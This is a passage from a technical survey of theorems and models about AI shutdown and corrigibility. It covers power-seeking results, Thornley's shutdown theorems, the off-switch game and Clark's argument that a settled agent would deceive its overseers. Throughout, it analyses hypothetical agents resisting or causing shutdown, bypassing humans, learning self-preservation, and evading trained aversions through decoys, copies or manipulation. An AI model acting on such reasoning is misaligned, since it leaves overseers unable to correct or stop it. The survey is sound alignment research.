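A trained agent may not aim at the reward used to train it, and Turner has since criticised the theorem for this reason. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the work, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and objecting to its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. A footnote in a later version of the paper explains that the theorem assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not always.

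*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its result depends only on whether changing some setting, such as the rewards, can redirect the agent's choices. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead elsewhere, and no two of these rearrangements coincide, then settings that avoid shutdown outnumber those that lead to it by at least n to 1.

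A robot that always goes to its second-favourite ending is far from optimal, but it still shuts down in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1 to 4. In each of those 6, swapping the off state's reward with any room's sends the robot to that room instead. The theorem does not apply to a robot that presses its off switch whatever the rewards are, because no rearrangement changes its choice.

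Turner and Tadepalli found that many kinds of decision-making are retargetable. They also speculated that changing the reward function would change a trained agent's internal goals in a similar way, and that large-scale training would therefore produce power-seeking for most reward settings. Thorstad objected in a 2024 paper that this conjecture goes well beyond what they prove.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, deal with training more directly by considering all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. For example, developers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its behaviour. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

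Krakovna and Kramar place the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to other states it never encountered in training. Since training never tested how the agent values these states, rearranging their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. In their proof, they then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to.

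Suppose the agent receives 10 once if it shuts down, or 1 for every step it spends in a certain room. With γ = 0.8, staying in the room forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and the room worth 50, so the agent stays on. If there are n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. Therefore, in each family of goals related by these swaps, at least n/(n + 1) favour staying on, which is 90% for nine rooms.

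The result relies on rewards that are never negative. If shutdown is worth −1 and the room −2 per step, the agent compares −1 for shutting down with −10 for staying in the room, and shuts down. After the swap it compares −2 with −5 and still shuts down. An agent that gets negative reward for running can therefore prefer shutdown under both goals. The result also relies on shutdown being rewarded only once, which lets a modest reward for each step of running add up to more than a large reward for shutdown.

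Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks at random from all the goals compatible with it. Thorstad challenges this with the example of an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave the snake alone, even if they have never seen one before and could do many worse things with it. If the choice were random, the chance of leaving it alone would be at most one half and would fall with every extra option. Thorstad argues that today's AI models learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. They might likewise learn that they should honour shutdown requests.

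Such learning can easily outweigh the count. If training made each goal that accepts shutdown 27 times as likely as each of the nine goals paired with it, the agent would accept shutdown with probability 27/36, or 75%. The theorem doesn't establish whether the real factor is 27, 1 or something below 1. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among the assumptions they want future work to relax and test, and Thorstad grants that current training may give models little practice with shutdown requests.

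### When a means becomes an end

Training can also turn a means into something the agent values for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues show how this can happen when developers infer a reward function from people's choices, as they often do. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. A common learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards in the behaviour they are shown, but people also think about what will happen next.

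Marklund and colleagues prove that this method can learn long-run value instead of immediate reward when people judge single steps by both. Given unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. Longer comparisons produce a mixture of reward and value, the kind of error that traps the agent in their three-state example.

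The same mistake could also lead an agent to value running for its own sake, though they do not work through this case. Suppose an idle robot is useless now but will later do work worth 8, while a robot that is off will do none. People therefore prefer the idle robot, and the method would assign idling itself a value 8 higher than being off. If the learned reward were the same whether or not the robot had work ahead, the robot would still value running at 8 after finishing its work. It would then have terminal self-preservation, with w = 8, learned from people who wanted it running only so that it could work.

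## When do an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with a shutdown button?

Thornley proves three theorems about how an agent treats its shutdown button if its preferences meet certain conditions. Unlike a count of possible goals, the theorems can show what a particular agent would do if it meets those conditions. None of them assumes that the agent values survival. It may care only about coffee, facts or money, as long as it has a preference between a future in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does.

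The First Theorem applies in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent has three actions:

- **Prevent:** it tries to stop a press, which then happens with probability f.
- **Leave:** it leaves the button alone, and a press happens with probability g.
- **Cause:** it tries to bring about a press, which then happens with probability h.

Here f < g < h. The agent shuts down immediately after a press and otherwise keeps running. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, so it loses nothing by interfering. The coffee robot is not in such a state, because jamming the signal also lets the coffee cool.

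Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed and 0 if someone presses it, and f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Prevent is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, Leave is worth 5 and Cause is worth 1, so the agent chooses Prevent. If the two outcomes swap values, the actions are worth 1, 5 and 9, and the agent chooses Cause. Even a tiny preference leads the agent to interfere. If leaving the button unpressed were worth only 0.01, the three actions would be worth 0.009, 0.005 and 0.001, and the agent would still choose Prevent.

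The theorem uses six axioms about preferences and does not need these utilities. Some agents that no utility function can describe also satisfy the axioms.

### The six axioms

Below, X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means it prefers X to Y, and X ~ Y means it is indifferent between them. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y gives X with probability p and Y otherwise.

1. **Menu-independence.** If X ≽ Y when the agent chooses from one set of options, then X ≽ Y in every set that contains both. An agent that prefers tea to coffee still does so when someone adds water to the menu.
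2. **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. **Monotonicity.** If p > q, then X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y. The agent wants a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
4. **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.** If X ~ Y, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to the agent. For example, 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z ~ 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
5. **Backward induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges the action by that prediction. If it expects the lottery P after a press and U otherwise, it treats Leave as gP + (1 − g)U.
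6. **Indifference to attempted button manipulation.** If two trajectories t and t′ differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent, Leave or Cause in shutdown-influencing states, then t ~ t′.

Thorstad's menu-independence and monotonicity are the axioms Thornley calls Option Set Independence and Better Chances. Thorstad states monotonicity with ≽ in place of ≻, which makes it too weak for the proof. An agent could satisfy that version, prefer to keep running, and still be indifferent between the three actions.

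The sixth axiom allows the agent to care a lot about whether someone presses the button. It only rules out caring about the attempt to interfere independently of its results.

### The proof of the First Theorem

The theorem is that, in a shutdown-influencing state, an agent that satisfies the axioms reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P and Cause if it prefers P to U.

A trajectory includes the agent's own past actions, so the future after Prevent differs slightly from the future after Leave, even if everything else in it is identical. The proof has to allow for this difference. U(Prevent) is what the agent expects if it chooses Prevent and nobody presses the button, and P(Prevent) is what it expects if somebody does. The same notation applies to the other actions. Suppose the agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent).

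1. U(Prevent), U(Leave) and U(Cause) differ only in which action the agent took. By axiom 6, it is indifferent between their matching trajectories, and by axiom 4 it is indifferent between the whole lotteries. The same is true of the three P lotteries.
2. Since U(Leave) ~ U(Prevent), U(Prevent) ≻ P(Prevent) and P(Prevent) ~ P(Leave), transitivity gives U(Leave) ≻ P(Leave).
3. Because f < g, monotonicity gives fP(Leave) + (1 − f)U(Leave) ≻ gP(Leave) + (1 − g)U(Leave).
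4. By step 1 and axiom 4, the agent doesn't mind if P(Prevent) and U(Prevent) replace P(Leave) and U(Leave) on the left-hand side. Transitivity then gives fP(Prevent) + (1 − f)U(Prevent) ≻ gP(Leave) + (1 − g)U(Leave).
5. By backward induction, the left-hand side is how the agent sees Prevent and the right-hand side is how it sees Leave, so it prefers Prevent to Leave.

The same argument with h in place of g shows that the agent prefers Prevent to Cause. The argument assumes menu-independence throughout, which allows comparisons between lotteries without listing the other options. Thornley also assumes that an agent never picks an action when it prefers another available one, so this agent reliably chooses Prevent. If it instead prefers P to U, the same steps show that it reliably chooses Cause.

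Soares and colleagues' theorem concerned the incentives of agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's theorem covers more kinds of agent and shows what they actually choose, but not how often an agent will prefer one future to the other.

### Preferences fine enough for useful work

The Second Theorem keeps menu-independence and transitivity, and adds completeness, which requires X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for every pair of lotteries. An agent with complete preferences therefore either prefers one of the two lotteries or is indifferent between them.

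The theorem states that if such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then everything it ranks above X also ranks above Y, and everything it ranks below X also ranks below Y. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. The proof uses completeness, which means that the lack of a preference must be indifference, so X ~ Y. If X⁺ ≻ X, then X⁺ ≻ Y by transitivity, and the other cases work the same way.

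Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time and find 0 to 5 facts either way, and for a given running time it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

Suppose the agent cares only about the number of facts and gives no value to its own running time (w = 0). It is then indifferent in the 6 pairs with equal numbers of facts, prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs, and prefers the short one in the other 15. If the two futures in a shutdown-influencing state were 5 facts with a long run and 3 facts with a short one, it would choose Prevent. Like Mao's archive AI, it can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival.

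Designers would need to make an agent exactly indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this indifference to a knife edge, because one extra fact in favor of either trajectory would give the agent a preference.

Thornley concludes that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. The theorem supports this but does not prove it, because it concerns only the number of pairs of trajectories, and an agent may face some pairs far more often than others. In this example, though, accounting for how often the agent faces each pair makes the problem worse, because an agent that runs for longer can usually find more facts and so would want to prevent most of the shutdowns it faced.

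### What a patient agent would pay

Interfering with the button in a shutdown-influencing state takes no time or resources, but real interference takes both. The Third Theorem accounts for this by representing a trajectory as a list of utilities, one for each step. For example, in ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ the agent gets a utility of 6, then 2, and then shuts down because someone has pressed the button.

The theorem assumes menu-independence, transitivity and completeness. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which means the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utilities at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in both.

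An agent is patient if it will accept less now for enough more later. Let i be its utility at an early step and j its utility at a later one, with a, b and c standing for the utilities before, between and after them. Thornley defines patience by two preferences, where e is the early sacrifice and k and l set the later amounts:

- ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩
- ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

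The theorem states that whenever both hold, so does at least one of these:

- ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩
- ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

In the first case, the agent would accept an early loss of e to avoid a later shutdown, and in the second, to cause one.

To prove this, compare ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, in which the agent keeps running, with ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩. By completeness, the agent likes one of them at least as much as the other. If it likes running at least as much as shutdown, the first result follows from the first patience preference and transitivity. If it likes shutdown at least as much as running, the second result follows from the second patience preference.

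Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care about an extra step in which it finds nothing. In symbols, ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By transitivity, the agent would rather have 101 facts and a later shutdown than 50 facts and an earlier one, so it would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutting down at the second.

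This agent requires about two later facts for each one it gives up. A more patient agent that required only 1.2 for each would sacrifice as many as 84 facts for the same 101. In both cases, the sacrifice is certain to work. If it worked only half the time, the agent would face a gamble between 101 facts and none, and the preferences in the example do not determine whether it would accept the gamble.

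Designers could make agents less patient, so that they would give up less to control the button. But an agent with no patience would ignore everything beyond its next step, and Thornley expects such an agent to be of little use. The approach would work only if people could ensure that interfering required a bigger sacrifice than the agent would accept.

### What each escape gives up

An agent that can interfere with the shutdown button but reliably doesn't must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, Thornley (2024) asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable. Thornley finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

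| Escape | Condition it denies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the value of shutdown so that it always equals the value of continuing | Menu-independence | The balance is fragile |
| Give the agent no preference between shorter and longer runs | Completeness | Ordinary training tends to produce complete preferences |
| Make the agent averse to manipulating its button | Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The aversion may be too narrow or too weak |
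| Build an agent that does not look even one step ahead | Backward induction | The agent would be of little use |
| Make the agent impatient | Patience | The agent becomes less useful too |

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the value of shutdown. Suppose the coffee robot's designers set it equal to the value of the best delivery the robot could make. If the robot can deliver only lukewarm coffee, worth 0.9, shutdown is also worth 0.9 and the robot is indifferent between them. If hot coffee, worth 1, also becomes available, shutdown is worth 1 and the robot prefers it to lukewarm coffee. Adding an option has changed the robot's preference between the two it already had, which violates menu-independence.

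*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives two reasons why such a balance is fragile. In a simple version, a slight benefit can lead the agent to interfere with its shutdown button, for example if it finds another use for the button's parts. If the designers instead keep the agent exactly indifferent at every moment, its preferences often don't determine which action it takes.

The second escape avoids the First Theorem without violating any of its six axioms. Neither part of the theorem applies to an agent with no preference between U and P. Thornley now favours this approach and would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

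The remaining axioms look like less promising ones for an agent to violate. Monotonicity seems necessary for sensible choice under uncertainty. Thornley finds it hard to see how violating transitivity or the axiom on indifference-shifted lotteries would keep an agent shutdownable.

### Agents that seek shutdown

The second part of the First Theorem describes agents that want to shut down, and Thornley's shutdown problem rules these out too. Such an agent shuts down when asked, but Thornley points out that it is less useful and could misbehave on purpose to get someone to press the button.

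Some researchers do not consider seeking shutdown a fault. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend building agents that want to shut down and argue that their proposal can overcome the risk of manipulation. Thorstad permits an agent to cause a shutdown request, and an objection to Thornley's argument from June 2026 shows why causing one might be good behaviour.

### What a shutdown request changes

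Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes only the preferences an agent has when nobody has asked it for anything. A request can change what an agent prefers. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. To include preferences that depend on a request, Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

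A request to shut down first gives the agent information. People usually have a reason for asking, so the agent should think it more likely that continuing would end badly. Suppose the agent that valued continuing at 10 now thinks there is a 20% chance of a disaster worth −100. Continuing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and shutdown is still worth 0. With the same pressing chances as before, Prevent is worth −10.8, Leave −6 and Cause −1.2. The agent satisfies all six axioms, and the theorem now implies that it will press its own button. That breaks Thornley's rule against causing a press, although the agent is doing what the person asked. The off-switch game, a model of a robot that is unsure what its owner wants, relies on a similar effect.

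The request also becomes part of the history. An agent that respects human preferences may not care whether it chose Prevent or Cause when nobody had asked it to shut down, but it will care whether it pressed the button or tried to prevent a press after someone asked. Such an agent violates the sixth axiom, so the First Theorem does not apply to it.

In the original example, with continuing worth 10 and no new information, suppose defying a request lowers the agent's utility by c. Prevent is then worth 9 − c and Leave is still worth 5, so the agent leaves the button alone if c is above 4.

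Thorstad disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would accept shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thornley argues that developers may fail to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent that didn't always do what people want could still stop when they urgently warned it of a catastrophe, just as a disobedient dog doesn't eat its owner.

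### Whether training can produce the aversion

Thornley anticipated that developers might try to violate the sixth axiom by training agents not to interfere with their shutdown buttons, and gave two reasons to doubt that this would work reliably.

One problem is that the agent's aversion to interfering with the button might be too narrow. Developers could penalise an agent whenever it blocked access to the button, until it stopped. The agent might have learned not to interfere with shutdown in general, or only not to block the button in the ways they had tested. In the second case, it could still hide its behaviour, mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. Developers could train against each of these, but they could not tell from the agent's good behaviour whether it had learned the general rule. The Third Theorem implies that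 a patient agent might also put considerable effort into finding a method they had missed.

The aversion might also be too weak. If c is 5, the agent in the example leaves its button alone after a request. If it later finds an opportunity worth 100 instead of 10, Prevent is worth 90 − 5 = 85 and Leave is worth 50, so it interferes. Stopping the agent would now take a c above 40, and developers may never have tested it with so much at stake.

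In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study how strong such a motive must be. In their model, a robot knows whether a person has asked it to shut down, and its preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about tasks. They prove that the robot is guaranteed never to block a shutdown someone wants, or cause one nobody wants, only if the value it gives to shutting down depends on whether the person asked for it.

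Benavoli and colleagues give an example of such a robot, which gets a bonus for complying. The bonus must exceed anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If each task can bring up to 10, the bonus must be above 10 for one task and above 30 for three. No finite bonus is enough for an unlimited number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to compare tasks. They therefore give compliance strict priority and use the value of the tasks only to choose among actions that comply equally well. They suggest building in this priority and having the robot learn only the value of its tasks. If the robot had to learn about shutdown from examples that left out what the person had asked, it would adopt whichever choice was more common in those examples.

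Strict priority would address the worry about strength in this model, but not the worry about generality. The person's request is fixed in the model, so the robot cannot influence it. A real robot that could make more progress on its tasks by staying on might obey every request and still try to prevent anyone from making one.

Thornley later argued that a general aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to train for a further reason: what counts as resisting depends on what people want. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by doing good work is not. In the same paper, Thornley warns that developers may reward the wrong behaviour and that an agent may start working against its training partway through. Thornley still considers a reliable aversion a good target, and proposes another line of defence in case it fails, which is to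 give the agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

Thorstad answers that developers need to train this specific aversion only if their agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as proof that AI systems will resist shutdown, since the theorems do not establish that agents disregard people's wishes.

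However, both effects of a request depend on what the agent cares about. Suppose an agent wants only to discover facts. It may learn from a shutdown request that people dislike what it is doing, but this gives it no reason to expect to discover fewer facts if it continues. It also learns that the button is now more likely to be pressed, and the First Theorem still applies to it.

Thorstad's model also begins with the shutdown request, so it does not cover an agent that acts earlier to prevent one, for example by hiding a mistake. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem forbids acting this way. To comply, an agent would have to respect what people would want if they knew more, as well as what they have already asked for.

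Thornley's and Thorstad's positions are more compatible than they look. Thornley's main claim about training is that it cannot yet give real assurance that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad's objection does not provide that assurance. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show that agents would resist an urgent request to stop, and Thornley's doubts about training do not show this either.

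## Does uncertainty about its goal make an agent accept shutdown?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that wants whatever its human wants but isn't sure what that is. If the human reaches for the off switch, the robot learns something about its own goal, so it has a reason to care why it is being stopped. An agent that wants only to discover facts has little reason to care.

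The game has a single round. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- **Act:** it bypasses the human, for example by disabling the switch, and the result is worth U.
- **Switch off:** it shuts itself down, which is worth 0.
- **Wait:** it tells the human what it intends to do. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

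A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Waiting therefore brings whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Waiting is therefore never worse, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

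Suppose the action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better than acting by 6, which is the expected loss that the human prevents.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose the robot also has a random electrical fault that would switch it off 30% of the time, as often as the human does. Acting with the fault is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, less than the 1 it gets by acting without it, so the robot would repair the fault if it could. It would still leave the human's switch alone, because the human's decision depends on U and the fault does not. Thorstad relies on the same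 difference in treating a shutdown request as information.

### Confidence and human error

People sometimes press the wrong button. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

Asking the human does better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so even a human who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is worth asking. The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good.

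| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about U is willing to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. They don't think this is always a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a clear task and a poor supervisor, so it shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot does the same calculation as one whose confidence is justified, so it may ignore a competent adult.

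They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U. The second term is what being overruled would cost if it happened at random, like the electrical fault. The first is what the robot gains because the human's decision depends on U.

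Designers could raise σ² by making the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The type of human error matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the value of waiting, whatever the robot believes about U and whatever mistakes the human makes. Suppose the human blocks good actions at rate a and allows bad ones at rate b. For the robot that is 95% confident, waiting is worth 9.5 × (1 − a) − b, and acting is worth 8.5.

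A human who approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so waiting is worth exactly 8.5 and the robot loses nothing by asking. A more careful human might block every bad action but also 11% of the good ones. Waiting is then worth slightly less than 8.5, so the robot bypasses the human. A confident robot therefore has more reason to bypass a cautious supervisor than a careless one, which is the opposite of what people would want from an off switch.

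*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a game in which the human first gives the robot examples of past choices, such as preferences between risotto recipes, and the robot uses them to estimate U. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such games with 30 imperfect examples each. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the human, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They also prove that if asking carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never asks the human, even one who is perfectly rational.

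### A robot with the wrong model

Uncertainty helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey gives an example in which a programmer makes a sign error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.)

A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a human preference that the robot has to learn. The robot's reward function also has a 10% chance of containing the error, which turns the −50 into +54. A robot with the error still doesn't know which preference the human has, but it rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so nothing the human tells it about that preference can change its choice.

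Adding a shutdown option doesn't help. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the shutdown order. The disaster happens 5% of the time and brings a loss of 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to use the robot at all.

This robot is uncertain, and its human knows what is best. But the robot violates the premise that its reward function and starting beliefs are correct except where it knows it is uncertain. Milli and colleagues' robot had a similar problem because its model left out something the human cared about. Carey points out that people want an off switch for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on everything else working.

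Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. In the example, this override lets the human follow a strategy worth 0.9 on average. However, the faulty robot has a reason to avoid the override if it can find a way.

### Information the human doesn't have

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this premise. In one of their examples, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

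| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. So the human benefits on average when the assistant runs legacy code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

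Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. An assistant that knows everything relevant that the human knows never needs to defer. In the cases between these two, a better-informed human doesn't always receive more deference.

In another variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other, which raises the average to 4/3. The human can then tell the type of code from the fact that the assistant asked, and can make better use of that clue by knowing the exact version. In other examples, the assistant defers less when it has less information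 or can send more messages.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Their assistant also has the correct payoffs, which real designers might fail to specify. If the human dislikes being bypassed and values each occasion at −2, bypassing the human half the time lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 0.75, and always waiting becomes the better plan. An assistant whose payoffs left out this dislike would go on bypassing the human. Nayebi instead uses ranked reward functions for agents with incomplete information, so that they don't trade deference off against the task.

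Carey and Everitt find conditions under which an agent designed to learn human values is certain to shut down whenever a vigilant human would want it to. The agent must know the human's values and everything the human observes, and it must control its own shutdown. The human must never request shutdown when continuing would be better. But an agent that meets these conditions is no longer uncertain about what the human values. It shuts down because it can work out for itself that shutdown is best, so its obedience doesn't protect anyone if it is mistaken about those values.

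### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Russell in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average.

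Now suppose her answer misleads Rob with probability ε. She might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or speak over a bad connection. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

Neth uses the same kind of calculation to show that an agent can be willing to hear a human's opinion but not to defer to it. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Rob meets these conditions and still doesn't defer. At ε = 2%, leaving the decision to Alice is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

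Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit of their game: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose the robot in the first example could find out U by reading the human's old messages. It could disable the switch, read the messages and then choose. That would be worth 7, while waiting is worth only 7 − 13e. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants, but leaving the switch in place may not be the best way to learn it.

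Neth also questions whether AI agents would value learning. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and agents that follow them may avoid information because it could mislead them. An extreme case is a robot that judges each choice only by its worst possible result. If the human sometimes errs, waiting could end in −20, so this robot would switch itself off without asking. An agent also can't be certain that it will update correctly, since exact updating is often too hard to compute. If Rob thought there was a 2% chance that it would react to Alice's answer the wrong way round, it would again prefer to book without asking.

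The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down human preferences correctly. But if people's answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its starting beliefs, which Neth argues are probably just as hard to get right as the preferences. A robot with strange beliefs might carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange, and treat people's objections as misleading signals.

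Neth's argument shows that deference isn't guaranteed, and gives reasons to doubt that failures would be rare. The 1.2% threshold is so low partly because the stakes are small, since even the worst hotel is only −10 for Alice. If a robot believed that its action had a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −10,000, acting without permission would have an expected value of about −90. It would wait if e were below 9% and otherwise switch itself off. Robots of this kind are therefore most likely to defer when they recognise that they could do great harm, and the danger is a robot that could do great harm but is confident that it won't.

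### An agent that sees no value in correction

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark examines an agent that treats its goal as settled, meaning that it sees no corrective value in human intervention. It doesn't expect to learn anything useful from being overruled, or expect people to catch mistakes it would otherwise make.

Suppose such an agent would achieve 100 units of its goal on average if nobody intervened. If people intervene with probability v, and an intervention reduces this by L units on average, the agent expects to achieve 100 − vL. With v = 0.1 and L = 60, that is 94 units. If v fell to 0.05, it would be 97, so the agent would benefit if people became less likely to intervene.

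The claim covers goals that take time and require the agent to keep running. It compares situations that differ only in how likely people are to intervene. People's ability to intervene, the resources they provide and the typical harm from an intervention stay the same. Clark accepts that the claim is nearly true by definition once these conditions hold, so its importance depends on whether real agents meet them.

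An agent can favor intervention if it values correction. Suppose half of the interventions still reduce what it achieves by 60, but the other half prevent mistakes that would have reduced it by 80. An average intervention now adds 10, so the agent expects to achieve 101 and would rather people kept intervening. It doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal to prefer this. A coffee robot might know exactly what its owner wants and still want the owner to be able to stop it from walking into traffic.

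Clark argues that a settled agent may want to avoid human control even if its goal is benevolent. An agent that aims at human welfare gains nothing by getting rid of humanity, but it could gain by manipulating the few people who can stop it. Those people might intervene because of legal liability or political pressure, even when stopping the agent would make everyone else worse off.

For example, suppose a million people each have a welfare of 1, and there is a 1% chance that the overseers will wrongly stop the agent, which would lower everyone's welfare by 1%. The expected loss is 100. If the agent could prevent this by deceiving ten overseers, the deception would lower total welfare by at most 10, which is all the welfare those overseers have. The agent would therefore deceive them.

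The result depends on what the agent counts as welfare. If each of the million people also lost 0.001 by living under an AI that nobody could really stop, the deception would reduce total welfare by an extra 1,000, and the agent would not deceive the overseers. Clark accepts that the argument fails for goals that include such a loss and for goals that forbid manipulation. But training may produce an agent with a narrower idea of welfare, because people's interest in staying in control is hard to measure.

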